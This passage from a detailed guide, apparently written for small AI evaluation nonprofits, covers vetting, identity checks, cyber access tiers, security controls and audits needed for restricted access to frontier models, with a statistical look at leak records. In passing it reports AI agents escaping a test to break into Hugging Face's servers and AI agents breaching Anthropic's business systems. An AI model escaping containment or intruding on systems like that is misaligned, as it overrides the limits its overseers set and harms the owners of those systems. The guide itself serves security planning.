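Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems (quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026). Even so, outsiders had reached a model that Anthropic was withholding because of its hacking ability. They apparently needed only a guessable address and one insider at a supplier, so vetting the companies officially on the list did not stop them.

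A third report, from October, also involves a supplier. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes AI agents reaching the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. This counts as another breach through a supplier, not as a leaked model.

Evaluators have their own suppliers, such as cloud hosts, transcription tools and freelance experts. A laboratory that checks only an evaluator's staff would miss the kind of gap that let strangers reach Mythos.

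### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have more access than any evaluator, and laboratories have accused several employees of misusing it. Besides the Google case, OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

A more recent dispute concerns an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it has not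 given details. It did not link the dismissals to METR when asked for its account for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub.

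Wang gives a different reason for her dismissal, saying OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she asked it to when she no longer needed the access. If she is right, this is a much better example of access persistence than the contractor's folder, and it happened inside a laboratory.

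Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers deny foul play in their dealings with METR and deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They also say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

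Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published what it found. Even on the least favourable reading, employees gave the information to METR, and none of these accounts accuses METR of passing anything on. The episode should therefore not count as a leak by an evaluator.

The researchers' dismissal reveals a problem with how evaluations work. An investigator needs someone inside the company to explain things, and that person has to decide each day what the investigator may know. Unless the two organisations have written down what the contact may share, the contact takes a personal risk with every conversation. The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors can see. OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors in November, so the working relationship survived. It is harder to tell whether employees still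 talk to assessors as freely.

### How little a clean record proves

None of these cases involves an evaluator leaking information from a test of a closed model. This is only slightly reassuring, because there have been few such tests.

Hurel and colleagues note that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that an evaluator has completed 30 engagements and nobody has detected a leak from any of them. If each engagement has the same chance *p* of a leak, and the engagements are independent, the chance that all 30 stay clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest leak rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

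(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 30 engagements, it gives 10%. At that leak rate, a laboratory that ran ten engagements a year would have about one leak a year.

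Ten per cent is the upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. An evaluator that leaks in 1% of engagements would complete 30 engagements without a leak 74% of the time, and one that leaks in 5% would do so 21% of the time, so we cannot reliably tell the two apart from a record of 30 clean engagements. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 clean engagements, which would take 20 years at AISI's pace.

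The calculation counts only detected leaks, so if half of all leaks go unnoticed, the limit roughly doubles, to 19%. Leaked transcripts are especially hard to detect, because copying a file from an evaluator's laptop leaves no trace at the laboratory. The record is also weak because, according to Hurel and colleagues, companies disclose few incidents and no comprehensive system exists for reporting them publicly.

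The engagements are also not independent, because one evaluator's 30 tests share the same staff, laptops and habits. A single intruder could compromise many of them at once. Thirty tests without a leak at one organisation therefore provide less evidence about evaluators in general than one such test at each of 30 organisations.

After three engagements without a leak, a small nonprofit's leak rate could still be as high as 63% per engagement, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. A newcomer therefore cannot earn trust through its record alone, and a laboratory that required a long record would be choosing only among evaluators it already knows.

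### Have evaluators leaked more than others?

By a simple count, they have leaked less. The cases above include six employees accused of taking or sharing confidential information, three incidents involving vendors or their software, one suspected distillation by a customer, and one leak of a model that had gone to approved researchers. Some of these are only allegations. The count also does not measure harm, since the LLaMA leak did far more lasting damage than the contractor's open folder.

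These counts also do not measure risk per person, because laboratories employ many more people than evaluation organisations do. Suppose there are 100 laboratory employees with confidential access for every outside evaluator, and that both groups are equally likely to leak. Six cases among employees would then correspond to an expected 0.06 cases among evaluators, with a 94% chance of seeing none. Even if evaluators were ten times as likely to leak as employees, the chance of seeing none would be 55%. The ratio of 100 to one is only an assumption, but any large ratio gives a similar result.

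The record therefore does not support the idea that evaluators are unusually likely to leak, though it cannot show that they are unusually safe. It is more useful for showing how leaks happen. Strangers reached Mythos through a contractor's environment, and LLaMA became public because Meta let the weights leave its control. A laboratory can close both routes without judging an evaluator's character, by keeping the model on its own servers and tying each login to a named person and an end date. It would also be hard to justify stricter demands on a nonprofit that reads 480 transcripts than on a vendor with access to the same model.

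## Verifying the organisation and its staff

A laboratory can tie a login to a named person only if it knows who that person is. It can start by confirming that the organisation legally exists and finding out who owns and funds it. It can then check each staff member's identity, criminal history and employment history, where they work, whether they are on a sanctions or export-control list, and whether they also work for a competitor.

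OpenAI has published two detailed sets of such rules, both for suppliers. *Supplier Security Measures*, from June 2025, binds companies that provide OpenAI with goods, services or software. *Professional services security measures*, from June 2026, binds subcontractors that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. Much of the 2026 document concerns the data and systems of OpenAI's customers.

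Neither document mentions evaluators. Both take effect through a contract, so they bind an evaluator only if its agreement incorporates them, and it is unclear whether any evaluator's agreement does. The 2025 rules are the more natural fit for a paid evaluator, because it provides a service. An applicant should ask which rules apply before spending money on meeting them. The answer may have changed recently, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards.

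The table compares what the two documents require for staff. Both also contain long lists of technical controls.

| Check | Suppliers, June 2025 | Professional services, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verify it, by no stated standard | Identity assurance level 3, or an equivalent that OpenAI approves |
| Criminal record | Background screening, with no stated period | Searches everywhere the person has lived or worked in the past seven years |
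| Employment and education | Not specified | Verify where the law requires or permits it |
| Sanctions and export-control lists | No search of staff names specified | Search the lists of the US Treasury, Commerce and State departments |
| Location | No staff in comprehensively sanctioned territories, places under a US "do not travel" advisory, or active conflict zones | The same three exclusions |
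| Named staff | Keep a current list of who has access to systems | Send OpenAI a staffing plan at least 15 days before work starts |
| Work for other laboratories | No rule | No similar work at the same time without OpenAI's written approval |

### The organisation's registration, owners and funders

*Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for security professionals who want fewer restrictions on Claude, describes how Anthropic checks organisations. An organisation provides its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's name. This could be a problem for a small nonprofit that operates through a fiscal sponsor, a larger charity that holds the nonprofit's money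 and employs its staff. Such a nonprofit should apply with the sponsor's registration and explain the relationship.

OpenAI's 2025 rules include an ownership test, but only for suppliers with access to bulk sensitive data about Americans or data related to the US government. Such a supplier must confirm that it is not based in a "country of concern", a US legal category that includes China and Russia. Investors from those countries must also together own less than half of it. A company owned 30% by one such investor and 20% by another would fail, although neither controls it. The 2026 rules require a similar assurance from every subcontractor, whatever data it handles.

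A charity has no shareholders, so it would pass the ownership test even if a single foreign donor supplied most of its budget. Neither document requires information about donors. A laboratory worried about outside influence should ask an evaluator to name its main funders, including any with a stake in a rival laboratory. The same list would help readers of the evaluator's report.

### Proving who someone is

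The US standard NIST SP 800-63 sets three levels of identity check. Level 1 gives some assurance that the claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a more rigorous comparison of that evidence with the person, which a company can do online. At level 3, a trained agent must deal with the applicant directly and record a biometric, such as a fingerprint or an image of the face. Higher levels make impersonation harder, but they do not establish whether the person is trustworthy.

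Most online checks are much less strict than level 3. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes one run by an outside company, Persona. The user photographs a physical government ID, may have to take a live selfie, and typically finishes in under five minutes. This check would not meet level 3 because no agent supervises the session. An evaluator that agreed to the 2026 rules would probably have to arrange a supervised session for each person, unless OpenAI approved something simpler.

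The two companies also differ in how many people they want checked. OpenAI's 2026 rules require the subcontractor to verify everyone it assigns to the work. For its cyber programme, Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who submits the application. At the higher tiers it also requires the organisation to attest that it runs background checks.

### History, sanctions lists and location

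Criminal searches under the 2026 rules cover the places where a person has lived in the past seven years. If a researcher left India in 2021 for a doctorate in Britain and moved to California in 2024, a search in December 2026 would go back to December 2019 and cover India, Britain and the United States. Where the law allows only a shorter period, the rules accept the longest period permitted.

The subcontractor does the screening itself, keeps the evidence and shows it to OpenAI on request. A five-person nonprofit would in effect be vetting its own director, so it would do better to hire a screening company. OpenAI may also demand further checks before it grants someone access. The rules don't specify which results would disqualify someone, so a security researcher with an old conviction for hacking can't tell whether to apply.

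Sanctions and export-control searches check names against government lists. They should be quick, although a common name can produce a false match that someone has to resolve by comparing other details.

The location rule is ambiguous, and an evaluator should settle its meaning in writing. In 2025 OpenAI barred suppliers from using staff "located in" the excluded places. In 2026 it told subcontractors not to "source" staff "from" them. The rule most likely still refers to where staff are located, so a Ukrainian living in London would pass and a Briton living in Kyiv would not. But a cautious administrator could read it as a rule about origin and reject the Ukrainian.

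OpenAI is willing to work with some people in conflict zones. In September 2026 it offered Ukraine's government access to its cyber programme to help protect civilian infrastructure. A team in Kyiv could therefore use tools that OpenAI restricts elsewhere, yet its members could not work for a supplier on an OpenAI contract. The cases differ because OpenAI chose to help a particular government, while the supplier rule is a default for companies it may barely know. But the offer is a reasonable precedent for an evaluator to cite when requesting an exception for one expert.

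The staffing plan requires 15 days' notice of who will take part, which is a practical problem for short tests. If a laboratory offered a week of access with ten days' notice, an evaluator could not meet that requirement unless the two had already agreed on a standing list. The subcontractor must update the plan within 24 hours of a staff change, and must tell OpenAI within two hours when someone with an OpenAI-managed account leaves.

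### Staff who test for several laboratories

The ban on simultaneous work for another AI laboratory applies to the people named in the staffing plan, not to the whole organisation, so a large consultancy can comply by keeping separate teams. A small evaluator would find this much harder, because the plan must name everyone with access to OpenAI's confidential data as well as the people who run the tests.

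Suppose the nonprofit with the virology questions has a director, an engineer and three biologists, and wants to run the same test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month. It could assign one biologist to OpenAI and two to Anthropic, but the director reads every result, and the engineer runs the scripts and can open all the files. Both would be on OpenAI's list, so neither could work on the Anthropic test without OpenAI's permission. If Anthropic had the same rule, the nonprofit would need permission from both companies.

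Asking for OpenAI's approval may itself breach an evaluator's confidentiality agreement with one of OpenAI's competitors. The evaluator would have to reveal that it is working for the competitor, and perhaps that the competitor has a new model ready for testing.

The rule addresses a real danger, the unintended transfer of know-how between laboratories. That concern is strongest for people who see training methods or model internals, and weak for someone who asks two released models the same 800 questions. Much of an outside evaluator's value also comes from comparing models. If different people test each model, differences in how they prompt or score can look like differences between the models.

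An evaluator offered this clause should ask OpenAI to limit it to staff who see technical secrets. It should also ask for general approval to work for other laboratories, so that it doesn't have to name each client. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator could run the tests one after the other, because the clause covers only simultaneous work.

The clause protects OpenAI's secrets but does little to keep the results independent. Neither document requires staff to declare that they own shares in OpenAI or have applied for a job there, either of which could make them too lenient. An evaluating organisation should have its own rule on both.

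### Verification for cyber work

The largest schemes for vetting outsiders are for security professionals, because harmless security work often looks like an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged when the scheme launched in February that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from the code's owner or from someone planning a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models were still refusing a high share of many defenders' requests.

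OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak. By September it had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The table shows the tiers above standard access at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
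|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but only on some models; GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models, for work such as penetration testing |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, and confirming vulnerabilities |
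| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

For Daybreak Blue, OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Red needs a separate approval, and its most advanced model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs another.

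Anthropic's requirements rise more steeply. The company aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A nonprofit registered less than a year ago would not meet these requirements, however skilled its staff.

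Anthropic gives individuals more access to its best model than OpenAI does. All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos 5.2, so a lone researcher approved for Defense Access can use it with some cyber safeguards relaxed. OpenAI lets a lone researcher use GPT-6.2 Astra only with the standard safeguards.

Both programmes suit evaluators poorly. OpenAI limits Daybreak to authorised defensive work on systems that users own or have permission to test. An evaluator's own practice network would meet that condition, but OpenAI does not list measuring a model's abilities among the intended uses. Some safeguards stay on at every tier, so a low score could still reflect blocked answers rather than limited ability. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that the company gave AISI and CAISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could evaluate it. An independent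 evaluator should ask for a similar arrangement and treat the cyber programmes as a fallback.

OpenAI has presented identity checks as a fair alternative to hand-picking users. It promised "clear, objective criteria" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), and one of its researchers, Fouad Matin, said no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). However, OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which requires judgement. The 17 participants it named in April were all companies, most of them large banks and technology firms. Some discretion is probably unavoidable, but OpenAI should then explain its refusals, which it did not do in August 2026.

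### The accounts that lost access in August 2026

In the middle of that month, individual researchers lost access to Daybreak Blue. One had used it for more than a month and got no warning, according to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Support blamed a technical problem and told the researcher to reapply. The new application came back as ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval. Two other users in the thread described similar problems.

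OpenAI said on a help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It wrote, "This was our error," and apologised. It invited those affected to apply again under its current requirements but did not promise to restore their access. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and support staff could not overrule or explain a result.

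OpenAI's wording suggests that the company removed people whom its system should not have approved in the first place. If so, some of the later refusals may have been correct. A few forum posts cannot show how many legitimate researchers lost access, because people who regained it had little reason to post. The complaint about the process is stronger, because a researcher who gets no reason and no appeal cannot get a wrong decision corrected.

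The rejection notice made this worse by combining two very different problems in one message, which told users that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". Another applicant, in *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, reported getting the same notice after passing the identity check at Persona, and said that Anthropic's programme had verified them instantly. OpenAI's decision evidently depends on more than an identity check.

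Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days, and it has an appeal form for banned accounts. But both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve broad powers to withdraw access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* allows it to suspend an organisation at its sole discretion, without a refund. The organisation must also guarantee that its application is accurate and report any material change. An evaluator should keep a copy of everything it submitted and save its results as it works.

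### What a verified identity does not show

An identity check connects an account to a real person. If that person misuses the model, the laboratory knows whom to ban or report, and the person will find it harder to return under another name. The check probably deters some people, but it does not reveal what an applicant intends to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

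Background checks add little when malicious applicants are rare and have no record. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 hypothetical applicants intend harm, and that screening catches three of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the honest ones. The laboratory would turn away about 500 honest applicants and still approve seven malicious ones. Malicious users would make up 0.07% of those approved, compared with 0.10% without screening. A laboratory therefore still needs to monitor people it has approved.

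Screening also assesses a person at only one point in time. An intruder who steals a verified researcher's login gets that researcher's access. An employee with a clean record can later help outsiders get in, as someone at an Anthropic contractor reportedly did with Mythos. The Associated Press quoted OpenAI as citing a "breach of trust" when it dismissed three safety researchers, whom it had presumably screened. A criminal record check could not have predicted that dispute, whichever side is right.

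For the virology nonprofit, the most useful checks establish which few people will use the helpful-only model. Strong proof of identity is reasonable to require, because the model is hazardous and only two or three people need to provide it. A seven-year search is harder to justify if the laboratory runs the model on its own servers and reviews every session. It would make more sense for staff who will work inside the laboratory for months.

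### Who cannot pass

The checks exclude some people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs in its identity check, and these may be all that a recently displaced researcher has. Independent researchers cannot apply for the higher cyber tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenAI's programme for biologists is open only to institutions.

Nationality can exclude people too. The US order of 12 June 2026 against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected foreign staff at American nonprofits as well as evaluators abroad. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in the same month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said this kind of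 government process should not become the long-term default.

The order lasted only 18 days, but it may affect vetting for longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Existing identity checks may not establish nationality, since Anthropic accepts driving licences, which often don't show citizenship. Laboratories preparing for another such order may start asking for passports.

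An evaluator can sometimes keep an excluded expert on the project by dividing the work. A virologist in a conflict zone could write and review all 800 questions before access begins, because that requires no confidential information. A colleague who has passed vetting would then run the questions on the restricted model.

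## Building the security controls a laboratory expects

The colleague who runs those questions needs a laptop and an account that an intruder can't easily take over. OpenAI's published security requirements for suppliers (2025) and professional services subcontractors (2026) are much more detailed than Anthropic's. An evaluator that meets them should have little trouble with most other security questionnaires, although OpenAI did not write them for evaluators.

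Anthropic's requirements come from its cyber programme and become stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, the lowest tier, Anthropic asks an organisation to attest that it uses multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replaces its API keys (the codes that let a program use the model) at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds company-domain accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and phishing-resistant authentication. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

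Anthropic also sets security requirements for Project Glasswing, through which it gives Mythos models to organisations that protect important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about 150 new organisations each had to meet these requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls the requirements strict but does not list them.

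In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access to AI models and described laboratories' security expectations as inconsistent. An applicant to Google DeepMind or a government institute should therefore ask for a written list of required security controls before buying anything.

The table compares the main numbers in OpenAI's two documents.

| Requirement | Suppliers, June 2025 | Professional services, June 2026 |
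|---|---|---|
| Report a security incident | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Close a leaver's accounts | Within one business day | Within one business day |
| Review who has access | At least quarterly | At least quarterly |
| Penetration test | Yearly, for suppliers of online services | Required, with no stated frequency |
| Fix serious flaws | Critical and high-severity flaws within 60 days, for suppliers of online services | Critical within 15 days, high within 30, moderate within 90 |
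| Independent audit | At least yearly | "Periodic" |
| Data when the work ends | Delete or return it, as OpenAI chooses | Keep it for seven years by default, then destroy it |
| OpenAI's right to inspect | During the contract and for one year after | During the contract and for one year after |

### Devices and data

A thief can read an unencrypted laptop by connecting its disk to another machine. Full-disk encryption prevents this if the laptop is switched off and the thief doesn't know the password. Both sets of rules require encryption and central management, in which an organisation uses one piece of software to install updates and enforce settings on all its machines. Updates matter because many attacks use flaws that software makers have already fixed.

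The 2026 rules also require organisations to be able to disable or wipe devices remotely. Staff may not use personal email or storage for confidential data, and they need OpenAI's written approval to use a device that the organisation doesn't manage. The best evidence of these controls is a report from the management software that lists every device, its user, whether its disk is encrypted and when it last updated. The report will omit any laptop that nobody enrolled, so a reviewer should compare it with the list of devices that have recently signed in.

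Two of the rules could surprise evaluators, many of whom use one company's model to grade another's answers. The 2026 rules bar third parties from accessing confidential data without OpenAI's written approval, and they define confidential data broadly enough to include a model's answers. An evaluator would therefore probably need permission before sending OpenAI transcripts to Claude for grading.

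The other surprise is that the 2025 rules, read literally, cover the homes of staff who work remotely. They require round-the-clock video surveillance and a visitor log at every location where someone may store or access OpenAI's data. The 2026 rules require cameras only where they suit the building and the risk. A remote team should get a written exception or do its confidential work in an office that complies.

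### Signing in

Single sign-on lets staff reach all their tools through one account, so the organisation can enforce a second factor in one place and has only one account to close when someone leaves. It also makes that account more valuable to a thief, so the choice of second factor is important.

Codes sent by text message are a weak choice because an attacker can build a fake sign-in page, wait for the victim to type in the code, and immediately use it on the real site. A passkey defeats this attack. The user's device holds a secret that it never sends, and uses that secret to sign a challenge tied to the real site's address, so a fake site at another address gets nothing it can reuse.

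Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to sign in this way to use its most permissive models, according to the company's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). Organisations can instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the rule for individuals tightened on 1 September to require a hardware-backed passkey. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that a credential nobody can copy also makes a hijacked account harder to resell. The alliance promotes passkeys, but its argument is sound.

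OpenAI's setting turns off account recovery by email and text message, and the company's support staff cannot restore access. Each researcher should therefore register a spare key and store it separately. A passkey does not stop someone who already has access from deliberately helping outsiders.

Evaluators' scripts also need credentials, often an API key stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can use the model until the key expires or someone revokes it. Replacing keys weekly means a copied key works for at most seven days. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a better method, in which the script proves its identity through the organisation's own cloud account and gets a short-lived credential each time.

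From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access and will no longer allow API keys there. Its instructions for the two higher tiers conflict because applicants must attest to replacing keys weekly but must also turn keys off before access will work. An applicant that moves to short-lived credentials avoids the problem.

Anthropic enforces some of these requirements automatically. According to its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a programme works only in workspaces (separate areas of an account) that meet its conditions. An organisation that leaves a forbidden key switched on loses access until it fixes the setting, which makes this stronger evidence than a signed promise. For laptop management, Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation.

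### Permissions and logs

Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their work requires. A biologist who only scores answers can't create accounts or delete logs, so neither can an intruder who steals the biologist's login.

People tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs, so both sets of rules require an access review at least every quarter. If Jasmine Wang's account of her dismissal from OpenAI is right, such a review should have caught her leftover access to an executive's email. The evidence for a review is a dated list of every account, with a decision to keep or remove each one and proof of the removals. Anyone checking this evidence should be suspicious if staff changed roles during the year and the reviews removed no access.

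With quarterly reviews, access that someone forgets to remove in January may last until April. The reviews should be a second check on a process that removes access on the day a person's role changes.

Logs help an organisation detect an intruder and work out afterwards what the intruder reached. Both documents require a log of every privileged action, such as creating an account or changing a security setting. The 2025 rules tie each action to a named person, while the 2026 rules also accept an approved service account, which a program uses. A shared "admin" login would break this rule, because nobody could tell who had acted.

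In a small organisation, the administrator can often erase the logs. The organisation should therefore send copies to storage that the administrator can't change, and send alerts to the director as well. Alerts for a few events, such as a new administrator or an unusually large download, are more useful to a team of ten than a vast log that nobody reads. The organisation can test its alerts by triggering one of these events on purpose and timing the response.

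### Flaws and incidents

Automatic scanners look for known software flaws. A penetration tester tries to combine flaws and mistakes into a real break-in, for instance by using a forgotten test account to reach a folder of transcripts. OpenAI's 2025 rules require a penetration test only from suppliers of online services, so an evaluator that just delivers a report would not need one. The 2026 rules do not limit the requirement to those suppliers.

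Fifteen days is a short time for ten people to fix a critical flaw. If the software's maker hasn't released a fix, the evaluator may have to take the system offline or ask OpenAI in writing for more time. The evaluator should avoid booking a penetration test just before a model evaluation. It should also choose a tester who will check the repairs and report again, because the second report is the proof that they worked.

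Evaluators must report suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, so the deadline may pass before anyone knows whether data leaked. If a researcher loses a laptop at eight on Friday evening and mentions it at eight on Monday morning, sixty hours have passed, and OpenAI could argue that the organisation became aware of the loss when its employee did. Staff need a phone number that someone answers at weekends, and permission to report a loss before investigating it.

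The 2026 rules also bar an evaluator from notifying third parties of an incident involving OpenAI's data unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. An intruder in a nonprofit's file store could reach data from two laboratories, and the second laboratory would need a warning too. Before signing, the nonprofit should confirm that it may tell the other laboratory about such a break-in without naming OpenAI.

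Costs could be a greater danger to a small organisation. Under the 2025 rules, a supplier must reimburse OpenAI's costs from a security incident if the supplier's breach of the rules caused it. The 2026 rules require the supplier to reimburse reasonable remediation costs from any security incident, without mentioning fault. The main contract can cap the amount in both cases.

### What an audit report proves

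Both documents give a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification as examples of an acceptable independent audit. For SOC 2, an organisation describes its systems and the controls it uses to meet a published set of criteria, and an accounting firm tests those controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

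ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, check that they work and correct what doesn't. A certification body reviews the organisation's documents, then its practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. A laboratory usually learns more from a SOC 2 report, because an ISO certificate includes only the result, not the individual tests.

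Neither is always necessary. The 2026 rules allow an "equivalent independent review", which a nonprofit could propose as a cheaper first step. To prove it has a security programme, a company's in-house red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) can show Anthropic either document or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. Anthropic does not list an audit among the proofs it wants from small testing firms.

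An organisation can pass an audit and still have weak security, because it decides which systems the audit covers. A nonprofit could get its cloud storage certified while its researchers paste transcripts into a spreadsheet that the audit doesn't cover.

Auditors also test samples. Suppose 100 people left a company during the year and it closed five of their accounts late. An auditor who checks ten leavers at random has a 58% chance of missing all five.

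Anthropic lists both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 among the credentials for its commercial products. Neither prevented the Mythos Preview breach, which Fortune linked to a contractor. The contractor's systems may have been outside the scope of Anthropic's audits, so the breach doesn't prove that an auditor made a mistake. It is unclear whether the contractor had a certificate of its own. But a customer who relied on Anthropic's certificates would have had no warning of the weakness.

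A laboratory that receives a SOC 2 report should read which systems and dates it covers, which suppliers it leaves out, and which tests failed. The laboratory should then ask for a demonstration. For example, it could name someone who left the organisation last month and ask to see when each of that person's accounts was closed. This takes a few minutes and tests an important control, removing access when people leave. It also works for a nonprofit with no certificate.

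### Ten people starting from nothing

A nonprofit should start by protecting its logins from theft, because stolen logins make nearly every other attack easier, and leave the certificate until last. The times in this table are estimates for an organisation that already uses ordinary cloud services and has one technically capable person working on security about half-time.

| When | Work | Evidence |
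|---|---|---|
| First week | Give everyone two security keys; encrypt laptops; end the use of personal email and shared logins; name an incident contact | List of staff, devices and accounts |
| Weeks 2 to 4 | Enrol laptops in management software; set up single sign-on; replace long-lived API keys | Device report; sign-in settings |
| Weeks 5 to 12 | Collect logs; write policies; train staff; check suppliers; rehearse an incident; hold the first access review | Test alert; training record; signed review |
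| Months 4 to 5 | Commission a penetration test and fix what it finds | Test report and repair check |
| Months 4 to 8 | Run the controls for three months, then have an auditor test them | SOC 2 Type 2 report |

If the nonprofit started in January 2027, it could have its main controls working by the end of March. An audit period from April to June would include one quarterly access review, and the report might arrive in August. Extra staff could shorten the preparation but not the three-month audit period, during which the controls have to work.

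The nonprofit can apply before August. By February it could show a laboratory its device report, its sign-in settings and a list of what is missing. OpenAI's 2026 rules partly cover this situation. A subcontractor that finds a gap must report it without delay and propose a plan to fix it, which OpenAI must approve. An evaluator should seek that approval before it signs, because afterwards the gap could be a breach of contract.

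Some of the rules are hard to follow in a small organisation. Separation of duties means that the person who requests access should not also approve it, which is awkward when one engineer runs every system. The director can approve the engineer's requests, and a second person can hold emergency credentials in a sealed envelope. The nonprofit also needs someone to cover the engineer's holidays, because a 24-hour deadline still applies while the engineer is away.

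### If the laboratory hands over the weights

These controls are reasonable protection for transcripts and logins, but weights attract much more capable thieves, because anyone who copies them once has the model permanently. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, grades defences by the attackers they can probably stop. Hurel and colleagues cite it for its catalogue of attacks.

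| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

A well-run ten-person nonprofit could plausibly reach level 2. Level 3 is much harder because it requires protection against insiders. RAND recommends, among other measures, keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting the number of people who can reach them, and running a programme to detect threats from staff. In an organisation of ten, the engineer who would monitor everyone else is often the person with the most access. Levels 4 and 5 require specialised hardware, heavy isolation and security staff that no small nonprofit has. RAND doubted that even a laboratory could reach level 5 without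 government help.

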